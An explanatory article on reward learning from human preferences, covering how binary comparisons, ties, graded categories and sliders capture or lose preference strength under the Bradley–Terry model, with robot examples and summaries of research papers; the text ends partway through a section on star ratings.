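# Recording how strongly people prefer one agent behaviour to another in reward learning

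## What a comparison of two behaviours records

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for giving an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker, a goal that nobody can easily write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the *reward function*, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, and the agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring a high reward. That rule is hard to write for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a rough version often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. In reward learning from preferences, people instead watch pairs of behaviours and pick the better one in each pair, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain their picks.

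People usually compare two behaviours by giving a *binary comparison*, a label for which one they prefer. Suppose one robot sets a cup down in the middle of its saucer, a second sets it down slightly off centre, and a third drops it on the floor. A person who prefers the first robot to each of the others gives the same label both times. The label leaves out *preference strength*, which is how much better the person finds one behaviour than the other. Researchers have tried to record it, for instance by replacing the two buttons with a slider. How much such an answer adds depends on how much information the plain choice already contains, which is some, but less than one might hope.

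### The reward-learning loop

The historical model is the system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the true score.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the current *reward model* rates highly. A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network. In the second, the program shows a person two *trajectories*, which are recorded stretches of the agent's behaviour, as clips of one to two seconds. The third process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The new reward model changes what the agent does next, which produces new clips to compare.

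Collecting comparisons throughout training matters, because when Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to give an answer. With 700 answers, the agents performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained by reinforcement learning with the true reward function. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

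The contractors had four keys: left clip, right clip, "tie" and "can't tell". The program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". For every other pair, it stored the two clips and a label μ, which divides one unit of preference between them. The label was (1, 0) if the contractor chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) if they chose "tie". Contractors had read in their instructions that in the game BeamRider it is good to shoot enemy ships and "very bad" to get shot. They could use this to choose between two clips, but they had no key to record how strongly they preferred one.

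### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward of each clip, that is, the reward model's output summed over the clip's time steps. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of R₁ − R₂, the *reward gap*. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the model's many uses outside reward learning, from sports analytics to psychometrics. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model also remains the standard form for the reward models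 used to train chatbots.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels, by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison this is

loss = −μ₁ log P(prefers clip 1) − μ₂ log P(prefers clip 2),

and the program adds it up over all comparisons. If the person made a clear choice, the loss reduces to log(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward of the preferred clip minus the reward of the other. Only gaps enter the formula. Adding the same constant to every clip's reward changes nothing.

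Suppose two questions each ask a person to compare two clips of a robot carrying a cup. The better clip's reward is higher by 0.4 in the first question and by 3 in the second, so the formula gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.95 that the person chooses it. If the person answers each question once, the most likely result, with a probability of about 57%, is that both answers favour the better clip. The database then holds μ = (1, 0) for both questions, with no record that the reward gap was larger in the second.

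Asking each question twenty times would help. The better clip would win 12 times on average in the first case and 19 times in the second, and inverting the formula gives log(12/8) ≈ 0.41 and log(19/1) ≈ 2.94, close to the true gaps. But with a true gap of 3, there is a 38% chance that the better clip wins all twenty times, and the estimate, log(20/0), is then infinite.

A tie, recorded as μ = (½, ½), is the only answer in the 2017 system that specifies the size of the gap, because the loss is then lowest when the gap is exactly zero. Christiano and colleagues say that ties gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common. Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss is an old shortcut. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, point out that it breaks the model's statistical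 assumptions but can work well if the aim is only to estimate the scores.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

*Ordinal* information gives only the order of the options, while *cardinal* information also gives the relative sizes of the differences between them. Three trajectories with rewards 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as three with rewards 0, 1 and 100, so error-free binary comparisons give the same results for both sets. Cardinal information distinguishes the two sets but does not determine the zero point or the unit, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 describe the same preferences as rewards of 10, 20 and 30.

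Two sets of rewards that rank trajectories in the same order can favour different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent can either have the middle trajectory for certain or take a gamble with even chances of the worst and the best. If the worst, middle and best trajectories have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is worth 1 on average, the same as the safe option. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 100, the gamble is worth 50. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar case, in which a risky action usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe, while a safe one is always mediocre. By contrast, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put the options in the right order, which is true when the agent picks the best of several certain outcomes but not when one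 of the options is a gamble.

Cardinal answers also have drawbacks. A rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, while a comparison yields a single bit, but *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) shows that comparisons can still be the better choice if they are sufficiently less noisy. Scores can do worse even without noise. Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with perfect scores, computed from the true reward of each clip, and the comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots. They attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so much that predicting the raw numbers became a hard regression problem. They also note that the relative magnitude of rewards matters for learning on those same tasks. So a control task may depend on cardinal information even when raw scores are a poor way to collect it.

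### Three things people call strength

Researchers use "strength" to mean the size of the reward gap, how sure the person is of the answer, or the share of people who would give the same answer. These often rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse.

A person's confidence in a comparison does not always match the size of the gap between the two behaviours. In their 2017 instructions to contractors for the pendulum task, where the pendulum should point upwards, Christiano and colleagues expected many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells" in which it had swung off the side of the screen. A contractor who marks a tie knows that neither clip is better, while one who marks "can't tell" may be unable to see a huge gap. A person can also be very confident about a tiny gap, as when one of two otherwise identical robots stops a centimetre nearer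 the target.

Agreement is harder to separate from the gap, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the two together. One can derive the model by assuming that a person perceives the reward gap plus random noise with a logistic distribution, and picks clip 1 whenever the sum is positive. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model as a special case of a more general probabilistic model.) The choices then reveal only the gap divided by the typical size of the noise. If a second group of people judged the same clips with half the noise, every fitted gap would double, even though they cared no more about the outcome than the first group.

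Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example from language models where this fails badly. In one pair of answers, the only difference is that the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, the better answer gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerous advice. Both better answers would be chosen nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. The same problem arises for robots with the off-centre cup and the dropped cup, provided that everyone can see the difference.

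The option that wins more comparisons can have the lower average score. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, compares an option that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest with an option that always scores 0.85. The first wins 70% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher, and more data only makes the fit more certain. But the first option wins by 0.15 and loses by 0.85, so its average score is 0.15 lower.

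A 60% share is also ambiguous when there are several judges. It may mean that everyone leans slightly towards one clip, or that a majority strongly wants it and a minority strongly objects. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat the strength an annotator states and the agreement among annotators as separate signals. Here, "preference strength" means the size of the reward gap, which is the quantity the agent's training uses.

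### What binary answers still reveal about strength

In an appendix, Kaufmann and colleagues explain the 2017 system's success by arguing that binary labels can carry information about the strength of a preference as well as its direction. People sometimes choose the worse of two clips, and they do so more often when the clips are closer in quality. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, a model that predicts these probabilities correctly also has the correct differences in reward between clips.

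This seems to require asking about the same pair many times, which almost nobody does. But a neural network tends to give similar clips similar rewards, so twenty nearly identical pairs of clips, each judged once, can stand in for one pair judged twenty times. Chains of comparisons help too. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it must be larger than either, without anyone having to say so. These comparisons don't show whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C.

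There is some evidence that a model can learn strength of preference from binary choices. Kaufmann and colleagues generated artificial items with known rewards and fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to binary choices between them. The correlation between the sizes of the fitted and true reward gaps was clearly above zero in every condition, including one with no noise in the choices. Without noise, how often an item wins carries no information about the size of the gap, so whatever the model learned about size in that condition must have come from smoothness and chains. These were small synthetic problems, though, and the appendix describes strength learned in this way as indirect and possibly weak or noisy.

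The weakness is easiest to see in a single comparison. Its loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), keeps falling as the reward gap Δ grows and has no minimum. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. More comparisons do not solve this if they are all consistent with one order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these answers, but 20, 10 and 0 fit them better, and so do 100, 10 and 0. The data therefore determine neither the scale of the gaps nor their proportions. Statisticians call this complete separation. Butler and Whelan show that every observed outcome then gets a fitted probability of 1, and only the order of the scores is meaningful.

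Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, restate the exact condition for a finite fit, which goes back to proofs by Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. However one splits the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. An item that never loses violates this condition, and its score grows without bound. In the example, one contrary answer is enough to make the fit finite. If A and C are compared again and C wins, the best fit puts A ahead of B by about 0.42 and B ahead of C by the same amount. The information about size here comes from the judge's slips and changes of mind, so a perfectly consistent judge provides none.

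A neural network that can order all the clips correctly runs into the same problem, so practitioners limit the gaps in other ways. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, and tuned the penalty until the loss on held-out answers was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the gap is extreme. This limits the loss from a contrary answer, which would otherwise grow with the gap, but consistent data still have no finite best fit. Lambert reports that developers of language models usually make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. A hard cap on the scores always gives a finite fit, but Bong and Rinaldo object that it requires knowing the true range, which is often unrealistic. With each of these methods, the fitted gap between two clips depends partly on a setting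 the engineer chose, and not only on the person's comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure how much information about strength of preference is lost on real data, again with language models. They note that most preference datasets hold only one comparison for any given pair of answers, so choice frequencies cannot be recovered. Five annotators stated how much money they would pay for the better of two answers, over more than 25,000 pairs. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the stated amounts and another on plain choices, and checked both against amounts held back from training. The mean squared error of the predicted gaps between answers was about 56% smaller for the model trained on amounts. This suggests that plain choices had left out a good deal of information about strength, though the test favours a model trained in the same units, and squared error also penalises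 gaps that are right in proportion but wrong in scale.

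## Deciding whether a task needs preference strength

Recording preference strength takes people extra effort, so a project should first find out whether the extra information would change what the agent does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Many reward functions usually fit the same data, even when the data is unlimited. It doesn't matter which one the agent learns if they all lead to the same behaviour. Otherwise, the agent may learn the wrong one, and more data of the same kind will not prevent this.

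### When order is enough

If each action a robot takes in a given state always has the same result, and the data ranks all its possible trajectories, the robot should follow the top-ranked one, no matter how strongly people prefer it to the others. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states the equivalent result for language models. Two reward functions that rank the answers in the same order produce the same trained model if its outputs are deterministic and training does not penalise it for moving away from its starting point.

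These conditions are stricter than they look. Many reinforcement learning algorithms for robots reward some randomness, and the resulting agent takes slightly worse actions fairly often and much worse ones rarely, so the sizes of the reward gaps between actions affect its behaviour. The order must also cover whole trajectories, whereas people usually compare short clips. Suppose one route has clips with rewards 5 and 0, and another has two clips with reward 2 each. The first route has the higher total, 5 to 4. If its better clip had reward 3 instead of 5, the second route would have the higher total, 4 to 3, although the ranking of the clips would be the same.

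### A fast path that may end in a collision

Order is not enough when the agent can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Suppose a robot can take a fast path or a slow one. The fast path succeeds nine times in ten, for a reward of 1, and otherwise ends in a collision, for a reward of −x. The slow path always has a reward of 0. The average reward of the fast path is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × x = 0.9 − 0.1x,

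which is above 0 only if x is below 9. If x is 2, the fast path is worth 0.7 on average and the robot should take it. If x is 20, it is worth −1.1 and the robot should take the slow path.

A person who compares the three outcomes will prefer success to the slow path and the slow path to a collision, whether x is 2 or 20. If the person makes no mistakes, the labels are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which value is right. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a similar example to prove that error-free comparisons of outcomes do not determine the reward function.

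The robot often needs only a rough idea of preference strength. Let x be the gap in reward between the slow path and a collision, divided by the gap between success on the fast path and the slow path. If the fast path succeeds nine times in ten, the robot should take it when x is less than 9, so values of 2 and 3 lead to the same decision. If it succeeds 99 times in 100, the limit is 99. The robot can easily choose wrongly when x is near the limit, but those mistakes lose little reward. With a limit of 9 and an x of 10, wrongly taking the fast path loses on average only 0.1 times the gap between success and the slow path.

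Binary comparisons can be enough if people compare gambles instead of outcomes. If someone prefers the fast path, with its one-in-ten risk of a collision, to the slow path, we know which path this robot should take. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles over trajectories determine the trajectories' total rewards, apart from the zero point and the unit. But a person can't see a one-in-ten risk in a single clip, and a single answer may no longer apply once the robot gets better at avoiding collisions.

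A project can also start to need preference strength late in its development. Binary comparisons may be enough in a simulator where every action has a fixed result, but fail on a real robot whose wheels sometimes slip. Skalse and colleagues warn that the same data can be good enough for one environment and too ambiguous for another.

### Trade-offs between situations

Even without any risk, strength matters if one controller must handle many situations and cannot do its best in all of them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of answers can always select the language model its developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on only two questions, and each answers one of them better. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first question and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm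 must give them the same model, even though they prefer different ones. The proof also works for two robot controllers, one better in corridors and the other better at doorways.

The problem disappears if some available model is best on both questions. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while they trained a model on binary comparisons. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. They also ran a test in which annotators chose between whole models that differed on three questions. Training on preference strength, measured by the amounts annotators would pay, favoured a different model from training on order in only 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, however, strength led to an acceptable choice about 92% of the time, compared with about 33% for order.

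Binary comparisons can also miss a good compromise when one behaviour has to serve several cases. Suppose a robot can't tell three objects apart and must use the same grasp for all of them. A firm grasp scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three objects, a careful grasp scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and a sideways grasp scores 0, 0 and 1. The careful grasp has the highest total, 2.3, but it isn't the best grasp for any one object. The firm grasp beats it on two of the three, so standard reward learning from binary comparisons selects the firm grasp. This example is adapted from one about language models in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025).

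Zhao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm that learns from order alone will in some cases fall far short of the best achievable average reward, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the best achievable reward exceeds the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies the agent can choose from. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are. They also show that the factor stays below a constant if the algorithm gets some cardinal answers, and the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that people could flag especially poor results or give the size of some preferences, so a project may not need a slider on every comparison.

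### Reading strength from people's mistakes

People do make mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues prove that if those mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward function almost completely. But very large gaps are the hardest to measure this way. Suppose people choose success over the slow path 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If the gap x between the slow path and the collision is 9, the model predicts that people will choose the collision about once in 8,100 comparisons. If x is 20, the rate falls to about once in 485 million. No realistic dataset could distinguish these two values by counting mistakes on that pair. Intermediate outcomes, such as a light scrape along a wall, could break the gap into measurable steps, but only if the dataset contains them.

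Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that such extreme probabilities also make a model's other predictions unstable. In their example, options A and B both nearly always beat C, and nobody compares A with B. B beats C 98% of the time. A beats C 99% of the time in the data, but one trained model learns a figure of 99.99% and another learns 98.01%. The first model then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, while the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print about 96% for the first prediction, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

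This happens because a small change in a probability near 1 corresponds to a large change in the reward gap. In the first model, A is preferred to C with probability 99.99%, so its reward is 9.2 higher. In the second, the probability is 98.01% and the gap is 3.9. B's lead over C is 3.9 in both, so A leads B by 5.3 in the first model and by almost nothing in the second. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, both in the Bradley–Terry model and in any similar model where the choice probability rises smoothly with the reward gap.

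Xu and Kankanhalli then looked for the effect in a trained language model, Llama 3 8B, using invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third, in steps of five percentage points, and left out all comparisons of the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps happened where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that jumps happen than that the theory can predict where they happen.

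Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept less stable predictions or weaken the strongest preferences. They also find that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect. Asking people directly how much better one behaviour is than the other also avoids the problem, because an error of half a unit in an answer shifts the prediction by about half a unit, however strong the preference is.

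A better algorithm for binary labels may not help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives limits that apply to every method of learning from such labels, and points out that a label can be very unpredictable yet contain almost no information about reward, as when someone answers nearly at random. The form of the noise also matters. Zhao and colleagues consider people who choose each option with probability proportional to its reward. Doubling both rewards in a comparison leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the answers don't reveal which situations have more at stake, and the learned behaviour can again be far from optimal.

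Disagreement between people adds a further loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model and study how far the average user's satisfaction can fall below the best possible. In the worst case, the best method falls short by a factor of about β/2 and standard reward learning by at least about β, where β measures how sharply people's choices depend on the reward gap. The guarantee therefore weakens as people's choices become more consistent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that no method can beat the β/2 limit when each person gives only one comparison. A robotics project with a single judge avoids the loss from disagreement.

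### Getting the order from fewer questions

Preference strength can be useful even when outcomes are certain, because a project almost never has a full ranking of all possible behaviours. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C, even if nobody has compared the two. This follows because B's lead over C is A's lead over C minus A's lead over B. The plain labels "A beats B" and "A beats C" don't determine whether B is better than C.

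Recording preference strength could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 trajectories, and a binary answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case. Fifteen exact strength answers would be enough if each compared a different trajectory with the same reference trajectory. Real answers are inexact and will often confuse trajectories of similar quality, so the actual saving is smaller. Slider answers have also been proven to narrow down the possible rewards. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) obtains information about strength by asking which of two pairs is easier to tell apart.

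### What makes differences meaningful

All of this assumes that a person's "much better" and "slightly better" refer to a common scale. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out what must be true for such a scale to exist. In their account, a person only has to judge which of two options is better and which of two differences is larger, without giving numbers.

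Suppes and Winet list eleven axioms for these judgements. Most require consistency. For example, if one difference is no larger than a second, and the second is no larger than a third, then the first must be no larger than the third. Others require a rich supply of options. Any two options must have a midpoint, and a finite number of small, equal steps must be enough to cross any larger difference. If the axioms hold, there is a utility function (here, a reward function) that reproduces all the judgements. It is unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function that fits has the form a × utility + b, where a > 0. Changing a and b does not affect whether the robot should take the fast path, because it rescales and shifts the average rewards of both paths equally.

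In practice, the number of available outcomes matters. With only three, a person can say that the gap between the slow path and a collision is larger than the gap between success and the slow path. That shows x is above 1, but not whether it is above 9. Finding out requires equally spaced intermediate outcomes, to count how many of the smaller gaps fit into the larger one. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that a set of six items cannot satisfy their axioms, though larger sets should come closer.

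People might not have stable differences to report. Someone may be sure that a collision is worse than a delay, have no settled view of how many times worse, and still put the slider somewhere. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people struggle to give numerical scores but can reliably rank options. Ordinalists in economics accept only utility functions that represent order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes' answer, which was to treat differences as real but connect them to observable choices.

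Suppes and Winet propose several such choices. In one, a person who owns none of six household appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The trade they choose shows which improvement they value more. A robotics project could similarly ask whether someone would rather have the robot centre a cup it now sets down off-centre or catch a cup it now drops. Other versions use coin-toss gambles, or ask how much the person would pay for each improvement.

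Each version has its own assumption. The trades only work if the value of one appliance doesn't depend on owning another, and the gambles only work if the person neither enjoys nor dislikes gambling itself. If the aim is only to rank improvements, payments just need to be higher for larger ones. Whitfill and Slocum train on the amounts, so they also assume that an improvement worth five dollars is exactly five times as good as one worth one dollar. Suppes and Winet also defend asking people directly, at least in fields such as welfare economics. Their reply shows how to test for stable differences, but each project still has to check whether its own judges have them.

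### Questions to answer before collecting strength

- Do reward functions with the same order lead to different behaviour? A team can write down two plausible ones, such as x = 2 and x = 20, and train or plan with both. If the agent behaves the same way, the remaining reason to collect strength is to save comparisons.
- Will outcomes be less certain after deployment than they were in training?
- How precise do the answers have to be? If every plausible value of x is far below or far above 9, a few coarse categories will do.
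- Can people judge the risky choice itself? This may be easy for two paths through a room, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that deciding between two whole language models could take an annotator weeks.
- Which gaps affect the decision? If only collisions matter, people can give strengths for comparisons that involve a collision and plain choices for the rest.
- Do the same people give compatible answers when the team asks about a difference in two ways, for example with a slider and with a choice between two improvements?
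- What else could the team do with the time? Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. The same time would buy 6–10% more binary comparisons, which may be the better purchase if the project only needs the order.

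## Choosing how to ask

A team that wants to record preference strength can add an "about equal" button to the usual comparison, offer degrees such as "slightly better", or put a slider between the two videos. It can also have people rate one behaviour at a time, rank several, or compare one pair with another.

One answer can give at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that this is one bit for a binary comparison. The limit is 1.6 bits for three buttons, 3 bits for eight categories and 6.9 bits for a ranking of five trajectories. People's answers give less than this because some answers are much more common than others and people don't always give the same answer twice.

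### The clips and the wording

Watching the clips often takes most of the effort. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had twelve people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table into a bin. The session took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for their much shorter clips. If someone has already spent 20 seconds studying two videos, saying how much better one is takes relatively little extra effort.

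Lyu and colleagues' participants also found it hard to decide what mattered. One first assumed that the robot must never knock a can over, because it would then be unable to pick the can up. After seeing the robot knock one over and still grasp it, he gave collisions less weight. A change like this affects a binary label only if it reverses which clip the person prefers, but it can shift every answer about strength. Showing people the range of behaviour before they start therefore helps.

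Lyu and colleagues built an interface that starts with pairs of videos that differ widely and marks the moments in each video where something unusual happens. In a test with 42 people, who each judged 105 pairs, those who used it gave more consistent labels than those who used a conventional interface. They took significantly longer but did not report a significantly higher mental load. The labels recorded preferences between trajectories, so it is unclear whether the interface would also make people's answers about the strength of their preferences more consistent.

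The two clips should also start from the same situation. Otherwise, "much better" may only mean that one robot had an easier task. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both robots have the same start, goal and obstacles. People in that study also record a reason for each preference. This could help a team see whether "much better" referred to safety or to speed, although it doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

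The wording of the question matters too. Suppose one robot starts a clip next to its goal and dawdles, while another starts far away and heads straight for the goal. The first robot ends up in a better position, although the second made better decisions. Someone who judges by the total reward in the clip may prefer the first, and someone who judges by *regret*, meaning how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done, will prefer the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training could move people towards one of these criteria. Participants studied a worked example, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs from a delivery task, with a question worded to match their training. "How much better is this clip?" could refer to either the result or the robot's decisions, so the instructions should specify which one to judge.

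### Three-way choice

In a three-way choice, the person watches two clips and chooses the left one, the right one or "about equal". The program usually stores the answer as 1, 0 or ½. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines an ordinary pairwise query this way, with "equivalent" as one of the answers.

An "about equal" answer puts an upper limit on how strongly the person prefers one clip to the other, because people use it when the difference is too small for them to notice or care about. Offering this answer also makes the clear choices slightly more informative, since the person could have called those clips equal and didn't. The answers don't show how large a difference has to be before the person stops calling the clips equal.

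A few ties can be enough to keep the fitted rewards finite. Suppose a person finds A and B about equal and B and C about equal, but prefers A to C. This is reasonable if the two small gaps add up to a noticeable one. If the program counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, the Bradley–Terry fit makes A's reward about 0.76 higher than B's, and B's higher than C's by the same amount. If the person had instead clearly preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, there would be no finite fit.

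People seem to use the middle answer sensibly when the task is clear. *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots skills, reports an experiment in which participants judged which of two behaviours was closer to a fixed target, so each pair had a correct answer. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. Once the paper's measure of difference passed 0.4, they could tell every pair apart. When they chose one behaviour, they were right more than 80% of the time, even for very similar pairs.

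The button is less useful if people also press it when they are confused. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) gave people a separate "skip" option. Its program can choose questions by training several reward models and picking the pairs on which the models disagree most. These pairs often looked identical to people.

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) provides some evidence that recording confused judgements as ties harms the reward model. In its method, a language model compares text descriptions of two trajectories, then compares them again in the opposite order. If the two answers conflict, the program discards the pair. Storing these pairs as ½ instead made the reward model worse, especially early in training, when the language model struggled to judge the behaviours. Conflicting answers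 don't mean that the trajectories are equally good, so this result isn't a reason to discard ties that a person has deliberately marked.

A three-way choice suits large batches of short clips, particularly when many pairs are nearly equal. It doesn't help with the choice between the fast and slow paths, because people's preferences are clear and only their strength is unknown.

### Graded categories

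With graded categories, the person says that one clip is "slightly better" or "much better" than the other. The program can store the answer as a whole number, for example from −2 for "left is much better" to 2 for "right is much better", with 0 for a tie. The person makes only one more decision than in a plain choice and doesn't have to think in numbers.

The difficulty is in turning the phrases into numbers. Suppose the three degrees on each side are coded 1, 2 and 3. Someone who judges success "slightly better" than the slow path, and the slow path "very much better" than a collision, gives gaps of 1 and 3. The collision then counts as three times as serious as the delay, which is the largest ratio any answers can produce. A fast path that succeeds nine times in ten is worth taking up to a ratio of 9, so with this coding the robot will take it whatever people answer.

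If the team used 1, 5 and 25 instead, the same answers would give a ratio of 25 and the robot would take the slow path, only because the numbers had changed. It is safer to assume only that "much better" means a larger gap than "slightly better", and to estimate the sizes from the data. The team could also define the phrases by example, stating in the instructions that "much better" means a difference at least as important as that between a cup placed on its saucer and a cup dropped on the floor.

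Some language-model projects collected answers on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to binary labels. An eight-point scale has four degrees of preference on each side and no tie, so the binary label records which behaviour the annotator preferred but not how strongly. It carries at most one bit of information, while the original answer can carry three. A project may have good reasons to do this, for instance if the degrees turn out to be unreliable, but it should keep the original answers because nobody can recover the degrees from the binary labels.

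Graded categories suit projects that need only a rough idea of preference strength, or that rely on people with little time for training. They work best when the important gaps differ by a small factor. If one outcome may be 20 times as serious as another, the team needs outcomes of intermediate seriousness or a different format.

### A slider between two videos

Scale feedback replaces the phrases with a slider. The person drags a handle towards the better clip, and further if the preference is stronger. The program stores the position as a number, say from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right.

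A slider can record ratios that a few categories cannot, but it requires precise placement. Suppose the slider is 20 centimetres wide and a person answers the collision question by putting the handle at the end, 10 centimetres from the middle. To show that the collision is 20 times as serious as the delay, they must put the handle for success against the slow path half a centimetre from the middle. If they put it a little over 6 millimetres further out, the ratio falls below 9 and the robot takes the fast path. Sliders therefore work best when the differences being recorded are roughly similar in size.

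People also need to know what the ends of the slider mean. If someone moves the slider all the way to one end for a dropped cup and then sees a robot knock over the table, they can't record that the second accident is worse. Showing the best and worst clips at the start reduces this problem, though a robot that is still learning may later do something worse than any of the examples. Dollar amounts, which Whitfill and Slocum collected for language-model answers, avoid the problem because they have no upper limit.

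If the slider's handle starts in the middle, the program can't distinguish a considered tie from a question that someone clicked past without answering. The interface can avoid this by requiring people to touch the handle before they continue, or by offering "about equal" as a separate button.

A slider is probably most useful when a few people answer a limited number of questions about expensive robot trials and have time to practise. It is harder to justify with many contractors, because people use scales differently and users have judged a slider harder than a three-way choice. The stored number is only the handle's position on the screen, so converting it into a difference in reward requires an assumption about how people move the handle.

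### Rating one behaviour at a time

People can also rate each behaviour alone, for instance with one to five stars. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the term *critique* for feedback on a single behaviour, often just "good" or "bad". The program stores one rating per trajectory, and the difference between two ratings roughly estimates the reward gap. This looks efficient, because nine trajectories form 36 pairs but need only nine ratings.

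*Rating-based reinforcement learning* trains a reward model on such ratings. The model gives each trajectory a total reward, and boundaries divide the range of totals into one band for each rating. Training makes each trajectory's total more likely to fall in the band the person chose. The bands can have different widths, so the method doesn't have to assume that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. But the ratings don't show which of two four-star trajectories is better.

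In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues compared star ratings with binary comparisons on a real robot. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Pepper used only its right arm and always started from the same demonstration, in which the ball missed the cup. The program could adjust 50 numbers that describe the movement.

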